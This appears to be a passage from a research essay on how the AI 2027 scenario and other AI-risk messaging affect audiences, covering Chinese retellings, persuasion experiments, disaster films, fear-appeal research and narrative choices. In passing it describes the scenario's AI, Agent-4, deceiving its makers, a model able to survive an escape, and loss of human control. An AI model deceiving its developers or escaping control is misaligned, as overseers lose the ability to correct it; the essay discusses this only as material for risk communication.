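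Two other retellings each dropped one ending. The creator of the Bilibili walkthrough covered the slowdown ending, skipped the part about protests against the Chinese government, and told viewers to look up the race ending themselves. Liu Wei included only the race ending, which, according to the study, made doom seem inevitable. People who saw only the walkthrough would disagree with people who saw only Liu's version about whether AI 2027 is a hopeful story, although both versions kept the race with China.

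The second, much larger study, *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026), examined 61 Chinese sources on four Western essays. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, did the work during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. AI 2027 and "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the risks of powerful AI by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, each drew more than 20 sources. Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" drew 13, some of them written a year later because of his hedge fund's returns. "Superintelligence Strategy", which argues that countries may deter each other from building superintelligence, drew six.

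US-China competition is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43% of the sources mentioned it, nearly always in passing. The share was 60% for AI 2027 and 18% for Amodei's essay. In the earlier study, five of the nine items (56%) discussed or mentioned the rivalry, which is close to Duff's figure for AI 2027. The two studies aren't fully independent, since both include the AI Era article.

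One possible reason for the gap between 60% and 18% is that AI 2027 is a story and Amodei's text is an essay. DeepCent and the Chinese spies are part of the plot of AI 2027, so leaving them out takes some rewriting, while an essay is easier to trim. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial site, published nearly all of Amodei's essay but omitted the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. That paragraph was also more sensitive than anything a fictional company does, so caution could explain the gap equally well.

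Duff found that 85% of the sources took no position on the essay they covered. He considers this serious and sympathetic engagement, but a source that takes no position may do little more than list milestones. He also says the limits of human control are widely discussed, but doesn't give the share of sources that mention loss of control. His figures therefore show how often sources left out the race, but not what they covered instead.

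These comparisons are far from an experiment. A cautious writer who avoids mentioning China may cut both the race and the question of who should control a powerful technology, since that is political too. Both studies attribute the cuts mainly to self-censorship rather than government orders, partly because the AI 2027 website stayed accessible in China. Duff adds that Chinese readers may just be more interested in technology than in geopolitics. Some writers also copied from one another (several described the 71-page scenario as 76 pages long), so the nine items represent fewer than nine separate decisions about what to keep.

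Chinese readership is also hard to judge. In summer 2025, Yundan Gong of King's College London told the BBC that AI 2027 had not caused the kind of debate in China that it had in the United States, and that most discussion was on forums and personal blogs. By May 2026, Duff estimated that more than a million people had read Chinese coverage of it, and he had found articles in major technology and financial outlets.

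Both studies mostly measured what writers published, not what their readers believed. The Zhihu thread comes closest to showing readers' reactions, since many participants seem to have read the English original. It had 155,480 views and at least 36 responses at the time of the first study. Some people discussed how hard alignment would be, and others called the scenario semi-science fiction meant to influence American policy. People repeatedly complained that the scenario was biased against China, and one asked why former OpenAI employees hate China when so many of the company's staff are Chinese immigrants. A commenter on the study thought the stolen weights were a large part of the problem, because they challenge Chinese readers' pride in their technology industry and make them less likely to finish the story. A few people in the thread wanted their government to take a harder line with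 the United States.

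## What experiments and audience studies have measured

No published controlled study appears to have tested how reading a complete AI scenario affects non-specialists. *AI 2027* and its retellings have reached millions of people, but their effect on opinions is still mostly guesswork. The available evidence comes from studies of stories about other dangers and of shorter material about AI, such as headlines, excerpts, single arguments and a public talk.

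Studies also measure different outcomes, including how worried people are, how likely they think a catastrophe is, which policies they support, and whether they would do anything about it. These don't always go together. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and didn't name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both, or 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Rounding makes this figure rough, but people who expect AI to end humanity seem hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a political priority.

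### The closest test used experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. Each read a short passage, chosen at random from four:

- an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field picked as a vivid and emotional near-future scenario
- a warning about misaligned AI by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook
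- an older essay by Bill Joy on the dangers of new technologies, mostly other than AI
- a WIRED news article about AI that didn't mention extinction

People rated nine statements before and after reading, including one about whether others generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. On average, they became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Readers of *Situational Awareness* responded much like readers of the WIRED article.

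Field suggests that experts have settled worldviews that a short text won't shift. That may be true, but only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, and an experiment that small will usually detect only a large difference. Some written comments show how specialists resist a scenario. One participant saw no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to predicting the future by extending a line on a graph. Most non-specialists would have less technical knowledge to draw on when objecting, so we can't infer much about them from this result.

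### A warning that worked, and wording that didn't

Reading about AI risks can change ordinary people's views of AI in one sitting. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*). Afterwards, they thought AI was worse for society and were less confident that testing could make it safe.

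Each result is a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change. For AI's effect on society, the data fit a change about 147,000 times better than no change, and for safety testing, 37 times better. On whether AI would replace human workers, the data fit no change about seven times better than a change. The result for loss of control, the main danger in *AI 2027*, was inconclusive.

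Hou and colleagues tested the warning using only the people who read it, without a comparison group. These participants answered different questions about loss of control and safety testing before and after reading, so part of any change might come from the questions. Another 718 people in the same study answered the same two sets of questions but read neutral articles. Comparing the two groups would have dealt with this problem.

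The study mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changed what those 718 people thought of it. Half the articles were about language models and half about recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. Each article had two versions. One said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". When the researchers combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

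This bears on Gary Marcus's complaint that *AI 2027* starts to describe its AIs as if they were people. Even if he is right that it does, the technique may not account for much of the story's effect. But changing a few verbs in an explanatory article is a much weaker treatment than making Agent-4 a character with a plan.

The participants were also unusually careful readers. They received $16.50 each, and the researchers excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong. By contrast, most views of the 80,000 Hours video stopped before the end.

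A smaller pilot by Noah Wilson, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, did include a story. He gave 100 people, 20 of them his friends and family, one of four short texts about AI risk. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned and about 80% said they had become more supportive of regulation. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest on both, but the differences between the texts could easily be due to chance. Participants judged how much their own views had changed, and Wilson had no earlier answers to check this against. They could also have guessed from the warnings which answers he hoped for.

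### How far people move their estimates

Asking for a probability before and after reading avoids part of that problem, but the answers can be erratic. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read an argument for worrying about it, and estimated again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the rest left it unchanged. The average rise was about 1.3%.

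One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It was presented as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, but it ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates, so they weren't ignoring the content entirely. Still, some of the apparent persuasion in studies of this kind probably comes from asking people the same question twice.

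Counterarguments made a big difference. In the first poll, which listed some under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The first poll had only 40 participants, but it raises the possibility that including a critic in a retelling, as the BBC film does, cancels the story's effect or even leaves viewers less worried than before.

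The arguments that raised estimates most were about human activity getting out of control, for example through dangerous tools or the speed of change. Arguments about hostile or superior new agents ranked lower, and the argument from expert opinion ranked last. One commenter suggested that it ranked last because people learned from it that experts put the risk at about 5%, and many had started with higher estimates.

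A public event at Harvard shifted views more clearly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people who came to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that contains the Sable story. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes. Of about 180 people there, 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

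They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average went from 50.5% to 56.9%. The people who knew least moved most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
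| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The 60% figure represents nine people, and the experts' apparent move in the other direction represents two. The overall pattern across the four groups is much stronger evidence than either figure. Before the event, people gave similar estimates however much they had heard, so the pattern isn't explained by experts having started too high to go any higher.

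Unlike the readers in the AI Impacts poll, most of the people who changed their answers at Harvard moved in the same direction, with 29 going up and six going down. This makes social pressure a more likely explanation than random variation. Although the survey was anonymous, people had just spent an hour with a speaker who believes that building superintelligence would kill everyone, and the two men on stage wrote the study. There was no comparison group, and the survey asked people only after the event how much they had known beforehand, when someone surprised by the talk might remember having known less.

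The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before Soares's talk was about 50%, while AI researchers answering a nearly identical question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so that share had little room to grow. It rose to 96% afterwards, although the share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73% to 85%.

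### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics such as Paris Marx argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments on 10,800 people, 9,300 of them American and 1,500 British.

The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another saw five about present problems such as bias and misinformation, a third saw five about benefits, and the last saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone.

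The extinction headlines made people more inclined to say that AI could cause a catastrophe. Their ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this is weak evidence given the number of hypotheses the researchers tested.

Extinction headlines did not clearly reduce concern about present harms. The strongest sign of a distraction effect was in the second experiment, where people who had seen these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment found no drop. People thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe whichever headlines they saw.

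This is the best-designed study of the question, and it is strong evidence that readers don't trade one worry for another. But people answering a questionnaire can express concern about every risk at once, while legislative committees have limited time for hearings and newspapers have limited space on the front page. Marx may therefore be right about institutions even if wrong about the public. A politician could care just as much about chatbots and teenagers after reading *AI 2027* and still spend the week on superintelligence.

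Reading five headlines is also very different from reading a month-by-month story of extinction. If absorbed readers argue back less, a full scenario might have a stronger effect on how likely catastrophe seems. It might also leave less attention for other things. Hoes and Gilardi measured whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI, a useful test of action, but did not report the result in their article.

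### Bringing the date closer

A date such as 2027 ought to make a danger feel more urgent. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment in which political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested that idea for job losses.

In March 2024, Menon and Zhang divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group got no forecast.

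The nearer dates generally didn't make people more worried about losing jobs, and they didn't increase support for retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income. Taken together, the three groups given a forecast were more concerned about unemployment from technology than the group given none, but their policy preferences were no different.

According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), 2060 was the only date that significantly raised worry on its own. The researchers suggest that people may have found it more credible. If so, forecasts with short timelines would be less effective at raising worry, but testing this requires a direct comparison between the groups. One date can pass a statistical threshold while another narrowly misses it, even if their effects are almost the same.

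The forecast was also easier to doubt in March 2024 than it would be now, because coding agents were still poor and 2026 was less than two years away. Someone who has since watched an AI do a day of their own work might respond differently to the same forecast. A near date might also matter more or less for the danger in *AI 2027*, because losing control of a superintelligence, unlike losing a job, is unfamiliar.

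### Making a risk feel personal

A danger can seem remote because it is far in the future, but also because it seems to affect other people. *AI 2027* is mostly about a company, two governments and several AIs, so readers have to work out what their own lives would be like.

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built a system that puts the reader in the story. It asks people about their circumstances and uses their answers to write an opening, such as a doctor's appointment that is 14 months away because the government has cut grants for training specialists. People then continue the story in their own words, and when they pause, the AI suggests a few more words, which they can accept or ignore. The system mostly supplied concrete details, and the feelings came from the participants.

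The researchers tested this in two experiments, neither about AI risk. The first, with 1,007 people, was about science funding, and the second, with 894, was about protecting satellites from cyberattacks. In each, some people co-wrote a personal story, some read a story by an expert on the same subject, and some used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

The differences in the table are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. A difference of 0.5 means that a random person from the first group would score higher than a random person from the second about 64% of the time. The last row, which isn't in the study, is the second row minus the first, so it is approximate.

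| Comparison | Closeness: science | Closeness: satellites | Policy support: science | Policy support: satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal story against expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Personal story against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |
| Expert's story against unrelated writing | 0.44 | 0.52 | −0.06 | 0.13 |

Writing about their own lives made people feel that both risks were much closer. It clearly increased support for protecting satellites but had little effect on support for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less politically divisive. They also increased the number of policy questions from two to seven between experiments, so better measurement may explain part of the difference in effect.

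The last row is the most relevant to *AI 2027*, because a forecasting scenario is an expert's story that every reader gets in the same form. Reading such a story seems to have made the risk feel closer without raising policy support much. But the science story was about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment, and a story about what people would lose from a cut might have worked better.

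As at Harvard, people who knew little about the subject tended to change their views more. Among people in the science experiment who knew little about science funding, the personal story raised policy support by 0.32 standard deviations more than the expert's story did, but there was almost no difference among the rest. The pattern was weaker for satellites. People with few existing opinions about a subject are plausibly easier to influence, which is one reason to be careful about applying Field's result for AI experts to the public.

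The personal stories also seem to have worked more by making the subject feel relevant than by absorbing people in the plot. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers couldn't assign people to feel absorbed. But if the same is true of stories about AI, a gripping thriller about spies and presidents could keep people reading without giving them much reason to support a policy.

### From worry to action

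Researchers have measured whether people will act less than any other outcome, though it is the one campaigners care about most. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something about AI, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person saw four messages at a time, from a set of 18 short messages on six themes, and picked the most and least compelling. They repeated this 15 times.

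Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction ranked last overall and were worst or second-worst for most groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method produces a ranking, so one message had to come last even if they all worked. It doesn't show how many people any message would persuade, or whether those people would act on it. The researchers' focus groups also give reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The researchers also work in advocacy and campaigning, and their paper argues for a change of message.

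Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that *AI 2027* might fail with the public because people are bad at imagining exponential growth. A story in which AI research suddenly goes 50 times faster may therefore feel unrealistic and be easy to dismiss. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Responses to one-sentence messages about extinction can't show how people respond to a story that spends most of its length explaining how extinction comes about.

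A later set of focus groups suggests that a message can mention catastrophe and still appeal to people if it doesn't begin there. In July and August 2026, conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk as they heard them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a sequence that appealed to all four groups. It starts with current problems, such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moves to the Hugging Face hack and finally to possible catastrophes. The sequence still needs a randomised test, because focus groups can identify a promising message but are poor at measuring its effect.

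The table groups the findings of the before-and-after studies and experiments by outcome. A dash means the study didn't measure that outcome or doesn't report a result for it.

| Study | Concern | Probability or capability | Policy support | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | No clear change | – | – | – |
| Hou and colleagues, warning text | AI seen as worse for society | Loss of control: inconclusive | – | – |
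| Wilson | Up, by people's own account | – | Up, by people's own account | – |
| AI Impacts | – | Up very slightly | – | – |
| Kestin and Soares | – | Up, mostly among newcomers | Already high, up slightly | – |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Present harms: no consistent fall | AI seen as more capable of catastrophe | – | – |
| Menon and Zhang | Up with any date, not more with a nearer one | – | No change | – |
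| Ashkinaze and colleagues, not about AI risk | Risk felt closer | – | Up clearly for satellites only | Willingness to oppose satellite funding cuts: up |

Even the one entry under action covers only what people said they would do. None of the studies of AI risk followed up with the same people weeks later, so they measured only immediate effects. Someone who leaves a lecture hall thinking that AI has a 70% chance of ending humanity may be back to 50% by the weekend. Their estimate could also rise if the talk makes them notice news they would previously have ignored.

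### What happened with disaster films

Films about nuclear war and climate change have reached far larger audiences than any AI scenario, and researchers have studied some of their viewers. In November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the Midwest. Trippenbach and colleagues say it succeeded in making people think about the issue, citing a 1989 study of its effects by Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak.

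The effect of *The Day After* on policy views is much less certain. William Adams and colleagues polled Americans by telephone just before and just after the broadcast and found little change in opinions about nuclear policy, although many people had expected the film to turn viewers against the Reagan administration's policies. By 1983 almost everyone already knew that a nuclear war would be terrible, and the film didn't settle whether more weapons or fewer would prevent one. A reader who finishes *AI 2027* convinced that misaligned AI is dangerous faces a similar choice between slowing down and trying to build a safer system first.

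Trippenbach and colleagues argue that nuclear war was easier to imagine than an AI takeover, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, *The Day After* had an advantage that an AI scenario lacks. On the other hand, audiences have more to learn from a story about an unfamiliar danger.

In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down an ocean current and brings on an ice age within days. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed American adults after its release and found that 83% of those who had seen it were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. About half of the viewers said the film had made them more worried. Viewers also said they were more likely to take steps such as talking to friends about the problem. However, people who chose to see the film may already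 have been more worried. Only about a tenth of American adults saw it in the cinema, too few to shift national opinion much.

Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned British cinema-goers about the same film and found that, after seeing it, they were more concerned about climate change but thought it less likely to cause extreme events. They also had trouble telling the science from the drama. *AI 2027* could similarly leave readers more uneasy about AI in general but less inclined to believe in a takeover, because the one in the story happens so fast.

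## Which writing choices make safety the main point

At least six choices in writing an AI scenario could affect whether readers remember it as a story about safety, but nobody seems to have tested any of them on a full scenario. The table marks an option "inferred" if experiments or readers' behaviour in related cases support it, and "conjecture" if only reasoning does.

| Choice | Option that should favour a safety takeaway | Evidence |
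|---|---|---|
| Antagonist | The AI is a threat from the early chapters | Inferred, weakly |
| Whose AI can be misaligned | Anyone's, including the reader's own country's | Conjecture |
| Turning decision | Whether people can control the AI, with an answer to what the rival will do | Conjecture |
| Technical danger | In a scene, not a note | Inferred |
| Remedy | A workable one inside the story | Inferred, mostly from health campaigns |
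| Uncertainty | Stated plainly, next to the claim it qualifies | Conjecture |

### Who readers are afraid of

A story can frighten people about AI without making them cautious. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, reports that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support military AI. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that people who feel threatened by a rival may want the technology on their own side, or that a high risk rating may only mean that they consider AI important. If the first explanation is right, someone who reads AI 2027, in which AI is dangerous and China steals it, could decide that America needs more AI.

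The antagonist also matters because whom people blame can affect which remedy they choose, as it did in RAND's wargame. But the effect on ordinary readers may be small, judging by Zhang and Dafoe's survey.

A scenario meant to make safety the main point should probably introduce an AI antagonist early. AI 2027 has Chinese spies long before it has a plotting AI. It is less clear whether the AI also needs a personality. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that describing AI in human terms can make speculative minds vivid, but says researchers still need to establish what effect this has.

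### Whose AI can go wrong

If only the rival's AI can be misaligned, winning the race is the safe choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence serves a country's own interest once the cost of losing control is high enough compared with the other stakes. A much simpler version of the argument, with invented numbers, shows why a story needs to make the reader's own side fallible. Suppose that a country gains G from racing if it keeps control of its AI, has a chance q of losing control, and pays a cost C if it does:

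value of racing = (1 − q) × G − q × C

Racing to build advanced AI brings a gain of G if the AI is safe and a loss of C if it goes wrong, which has probability q. If a moratorium is worth zero, G is 10 and q is 10%, racing is worse than a moratorium once C is above 90. But a reader who thinks that only Chinese AI goes wrong would put America's q at zero, and then no value of C would make stopping worthwhile.

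AI 2027 never shows a Chinese AI that turns out well. The commenter who defended the scenario against SE Gyges suggested reversing the roles, so that the villains care more about alignment than the heroes do and win if the heroes race. American readers would then see their own side as the careless one.

Making China the careful country would break the link between being American and being safe, but it could also backfire. If careful China ends up ruling the world, American readers get the ending they already feared, and may conclude that America should have been both careful and faster. In a better reversal, America's misaligned AI would kill everyone, including the careful Chinese. Then neither winning the race nor being the only careful country is enough, and the obvious remedy is for both countries to stop.

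AI 2027 already contains part of this reversal. In the race ending, China's leader offers a pause and OpenBrain isn't interested. A writer could set that scene in Beijing and tell it from the point of view of the safety experts who frightened the leader, without making China more virtuous than it is in AI 2027.

### What people decide, and what readers see

In AI 2027, a committee votes on what to do about an AI that may be deceiving its makers, so the vote is a decision about safety. The vote's weakness is that the committee cannot make China stop too, which was JD Vance's worry.

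A writer could move the branch point to China's offer of a pause. Readers would then be deciding whether to accept a deal, and the usual objection to slowing down would be much weaker. But the offer comes after OpenBrain has built Agent-5, when it may be too late to stop. A writer who moved the offer earlier would need to give China a reason to make it then.

The scenario also has to give the decision to someone who could carry it out. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that every concrete scenario settles who may decide and who can overrule them, even if its writer never thought about it. If nobody in the story has the authority to enforce a pause, a vote to pause isn't much of an alternative.

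The development that makes the decision necessary belongs in a scene. AI 2027 explains the loss of readable reasoning in a box, but a scene could show it in a few lines. For example, a researcher could open the log where the model used to explain its work in English, find pages of numbers, and ask a colleague, who doesn't know what they mean either.

A journalist summarising the plot is more likely to see a fact in a scene than in a boxed note, and suspense seems to hold people's attention. But nobody has compared readers who learn a fact from a scene with readers who learn it from a note.

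### The same events, told twice

A writer can change which question readers want answered without changing the events. The table outlines the theft of Agent-2 and the committee vote in two ways.

| Event | "Who wins?" | "Can anyone control this?" |
|---|---|---|
| The safety team finds that Agent-2 could probably survive an escape | One line in a briefing on how well it hacks | The opening scene |
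| Chinese spies steal Agent-2 | America loses much of its advantage | Two companies now have a model whose goals neither can read |
| American cyberattacks do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan | The president fails to restore the lead | Nobody can get the copy back |
| Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them | A problem that could cost America the race | The danger from the opening scene, in a much stronger model |
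| DeepCent is two months behind | How long America can stay ahead | How long researchers have to learn what Agent-4 wants |
| The committee votes 6–4 | Will the lead last? | Will anyone find out in time? |

The last lines of the chapter could be almost the same too. Here is a version about the race:

> The vote was six to four. DeepCent was two months behind.

And a version about control:

> The vote was six to four. Nobody in the room could say what Agent-4 wanted.

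Readers of the second version still learn about the theft, the retaliation and the two-month gap. The rival is the reason people in the story are in a hurry, but readers are waiting to find out about the AI. I expect more of them to name control as the main point, though this is conjecture.

### Fear without a remedy

The communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why frightening messages sometimes change behaviour and sometimes fail. According to the model, people begin by judging the threat:

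1. They ask how serious it is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message.
2. If it seems large, they become afraid and ask whether the suggested action would work and whether they could carry it out.
3. If both answers are yes, they try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated.
4. If either answer is no, they try to control their fear instead. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists avoidance, rejecting the message and minimising the threat among the ways people do this.

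AI 2027 looks like a hard case for this model because the threat is extinction, the better ending depends partly on luck, and readers have no vote on the scenario's committee. The model predicts that many frightened readers will avoid the topic.

In experiments reviewed by Witte and Allen in *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals*, frightening messages produced both useful action and defensive avoidance. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 papers covering more than 27,000 people and found that messages worked better when they assured people that the recommended action would help or that they could do it. Messages without that assurance didn't backfire on average, so a story with no remedy is probably less effective than it could be, rather than harmful.

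Tannenbaum and colleagues also found no difference between moderately and highly frightening messages in the 21 comparisons of the two, so making an extinction scene more gruesome may add nothing.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, used 158 comparisons to separate the effect of telling people that a remedy works from the effect of telling them they are capable of acting. Frightening messages that said the remedy worked had an average effect of 0.35 standard deviations on what people did or intended to do, against 0.18 for those that didn't mention whether it worked. A random person who saw the message would do better than a random person in the comparison group about 60% of the time if the message said the remedy worked, and 55% if it didn't mention this. Telling people they were capable of acting made no clear difference.

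These results may not carry over well to AI. About 80% of the messages concerned health, where people can protect themselves by getting a vaccine or using a condom. In the 11 comparisons about environmental or social problems, frightening messages had an average effect of only 0.06. Those problems are more like AI, because solving them depends on governments and millions of other people. AI 2040 illustrates the difficulty, since its team thinks the plan would probably work but probably won't happen.

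A British exercise suggests how non-specialists respond to AI scenarios that offer no remedy. For GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), 32 members of the public discussed five futures that deliberately left out new government policies. They engaged with the subject, put safety ahead of capability and wanted the government to regulate, although a scenario full of loosely controlled AI systems left them feeling powerless.

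The facilitators explained why the remedies were missing, which may have made the futures seem avoidable. Safety was also just one of the four priorities offered, and it meant avoiding mistakes and misuse rather than controlling an AI with its own goals. Participants' main worries included mass unemployment and crime. Only one scenario included the possibility of an AI evading its safeguards, and it may have led participants to express fear of the unknown most openly.

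### Jobs and children instead of extinction

In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues argued that campaigners should start from worries like these. Jobs had ranked first and extinction last in their message test. Their explanation is that people defend themselves against reminders of death and engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives.

Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after prominent warnings in 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, amid news about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Search data are volatile, however, and don't necessarily predict lasting political pressure.

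They plan to use concern about present harms to win rules that also help with catastrophic harms. Anger over suicides linked to chatbots might lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. They admit that a campaign could instead win only parental controls and content warnings.

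There are good reasons to doubt parts of this advice. Trippenbach and colleagues rely on a theory that predicts how people respond to messages mentioning death. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of its predictions, and the data supported none of them. Those predictions were about when such messages work best, so the study didn't directly test whether people dismiss warnings about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the mechanism applies to AI.

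Writers can also make a danger personal without changing what the danger is. The personal stories that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested worked mainly by reducing the number of people who felt the subject had very little to do with them. A scenario about loss of control could similarly follow a nurse or a parent through the months when officials lose the ability to correct the AI.

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares defends speaking bluntly. He argues that listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment, so people who treat extinction as shameful to mention teach others to dismiss it. The shift that Kestin and Soares measured at Harvard is evidence against the idea that people can't engage with extinction at all, although that audience had chosen to attend.

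The plan is weakest at its last step, from present harms to catastrophic ones. Rules that would have protected a teenager from a chatbot may do little about an AI that a company uses only internally. Writing out the scenario makes this gap easier to see.

### Testing a remedy by writing the story

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that supporters of any ambitious policy test it by trying to write a plausible story in which it solves the hard problems. If they can't, something is wrong with the policy, but writing such a story shows only that the policy meets a minimum standard.

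Liability is one example. Suppose Congress has made AI companies pay for the harm they cause. OpenBrain still has Agent-4, still doesn't know whether it is aligned, and still leads DeepCent by two months. Liability may have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it doesn't resolve the decision OpenBrain faces now. The team accepts that a modest policy can be worthwhile without solving everything.

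Continuing a scenario past the end of the AI race is just as awkward for people who want America to win it. The AI Futures Project quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what a country would do with a one-year lead. It could attack the rival's computers, sell the rival its technology, or just enjoy the economic growth until the rival catches up. A writer who has to describe what happens next can't treat winning as the ending, and soon has to say whether the winner controls its AI.

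The team found a gap in its own plan this way. It wanted America and China to agree to a pause, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist. It added a crash programme to develop that technology, which changed what it wanted governments to do first.

GO-Science uses scenarios without remedies and leaves officials to supply them, but a member of the public reading alone may need the writer to provide one.

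The AI Futures Project lists drawbacks of scenario scrutiny. A busy policymaker can absorb a list of principles faster than a story. Writers may also become too confident in a future because they have imagined it in detail, and may choose policies that work only in that future. The team's answer is to write several scenarios with different starting points.

### Saying how sure you are

Probabilities fit poorly in a plot. The AI Futures Project points out that it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises advanced AI "with 38% probability". Putting all the doubts in notes keeps the story readable, but many readers then take every date as equally certain.

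Qualifying every claim can also make a serious warning easy to miss. In a November 2026 post, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance that AI misalignment would prevent people from living normally within a year at perhaps 20%, with death and enslavement among the reasons. Wennerberg complained that dry qualifiers buried this extraordinary claim.

A writer could instead separate what is uncertain from what matters most:

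> We don't know which year this will happen. If a company builds such an AI before anyone can check its goals, we think people will probably lose control of it.

This wording might help readers remember the condition rather than the date. Leaving the date out of the title may not make the scenario feel much less urgent, since nearer dates generally didn't make people more worried in Menon and Zhang's experiment on AI and jobs. But a forecast with no dates is much harder to check, so the story itself should still include them.

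### When accuracy and persuasion conflict

In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project ranked being correct as its first priority, explaining the ideas clearly and engagingly to a wide audience second, and reaching particular powerful groups "maybe third".

By this ranking, a writer who expects a race with China can't leave it out just to keep readers focused on safety. Leaving it out might not keep them focused on safety either, since the Chinese retellings that omitted the race mostly became lists of milestones.

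Many of the changes that could make safety the main point don't affect the forecast. A writer can open with the safety team, move the loss of readable AI reasoning into a scene and end the chapter on Agent-4's goals without changing any event or date. Choosing what to emphasise is a form of persuasion, but AI 2027's existing order and chapter endings are also choices about emphasis.

Other changes would make the forecast less honest. A team that doesn't expect China to be more careful than America shouldn't predict the full role reversal, and it shouldn't include a treaty it considers unlikely in the future it considers most likely. It can publish these as separate stories with different labels, as it did with AI 2040, but people who see only the forecast won't learn about the remedy.

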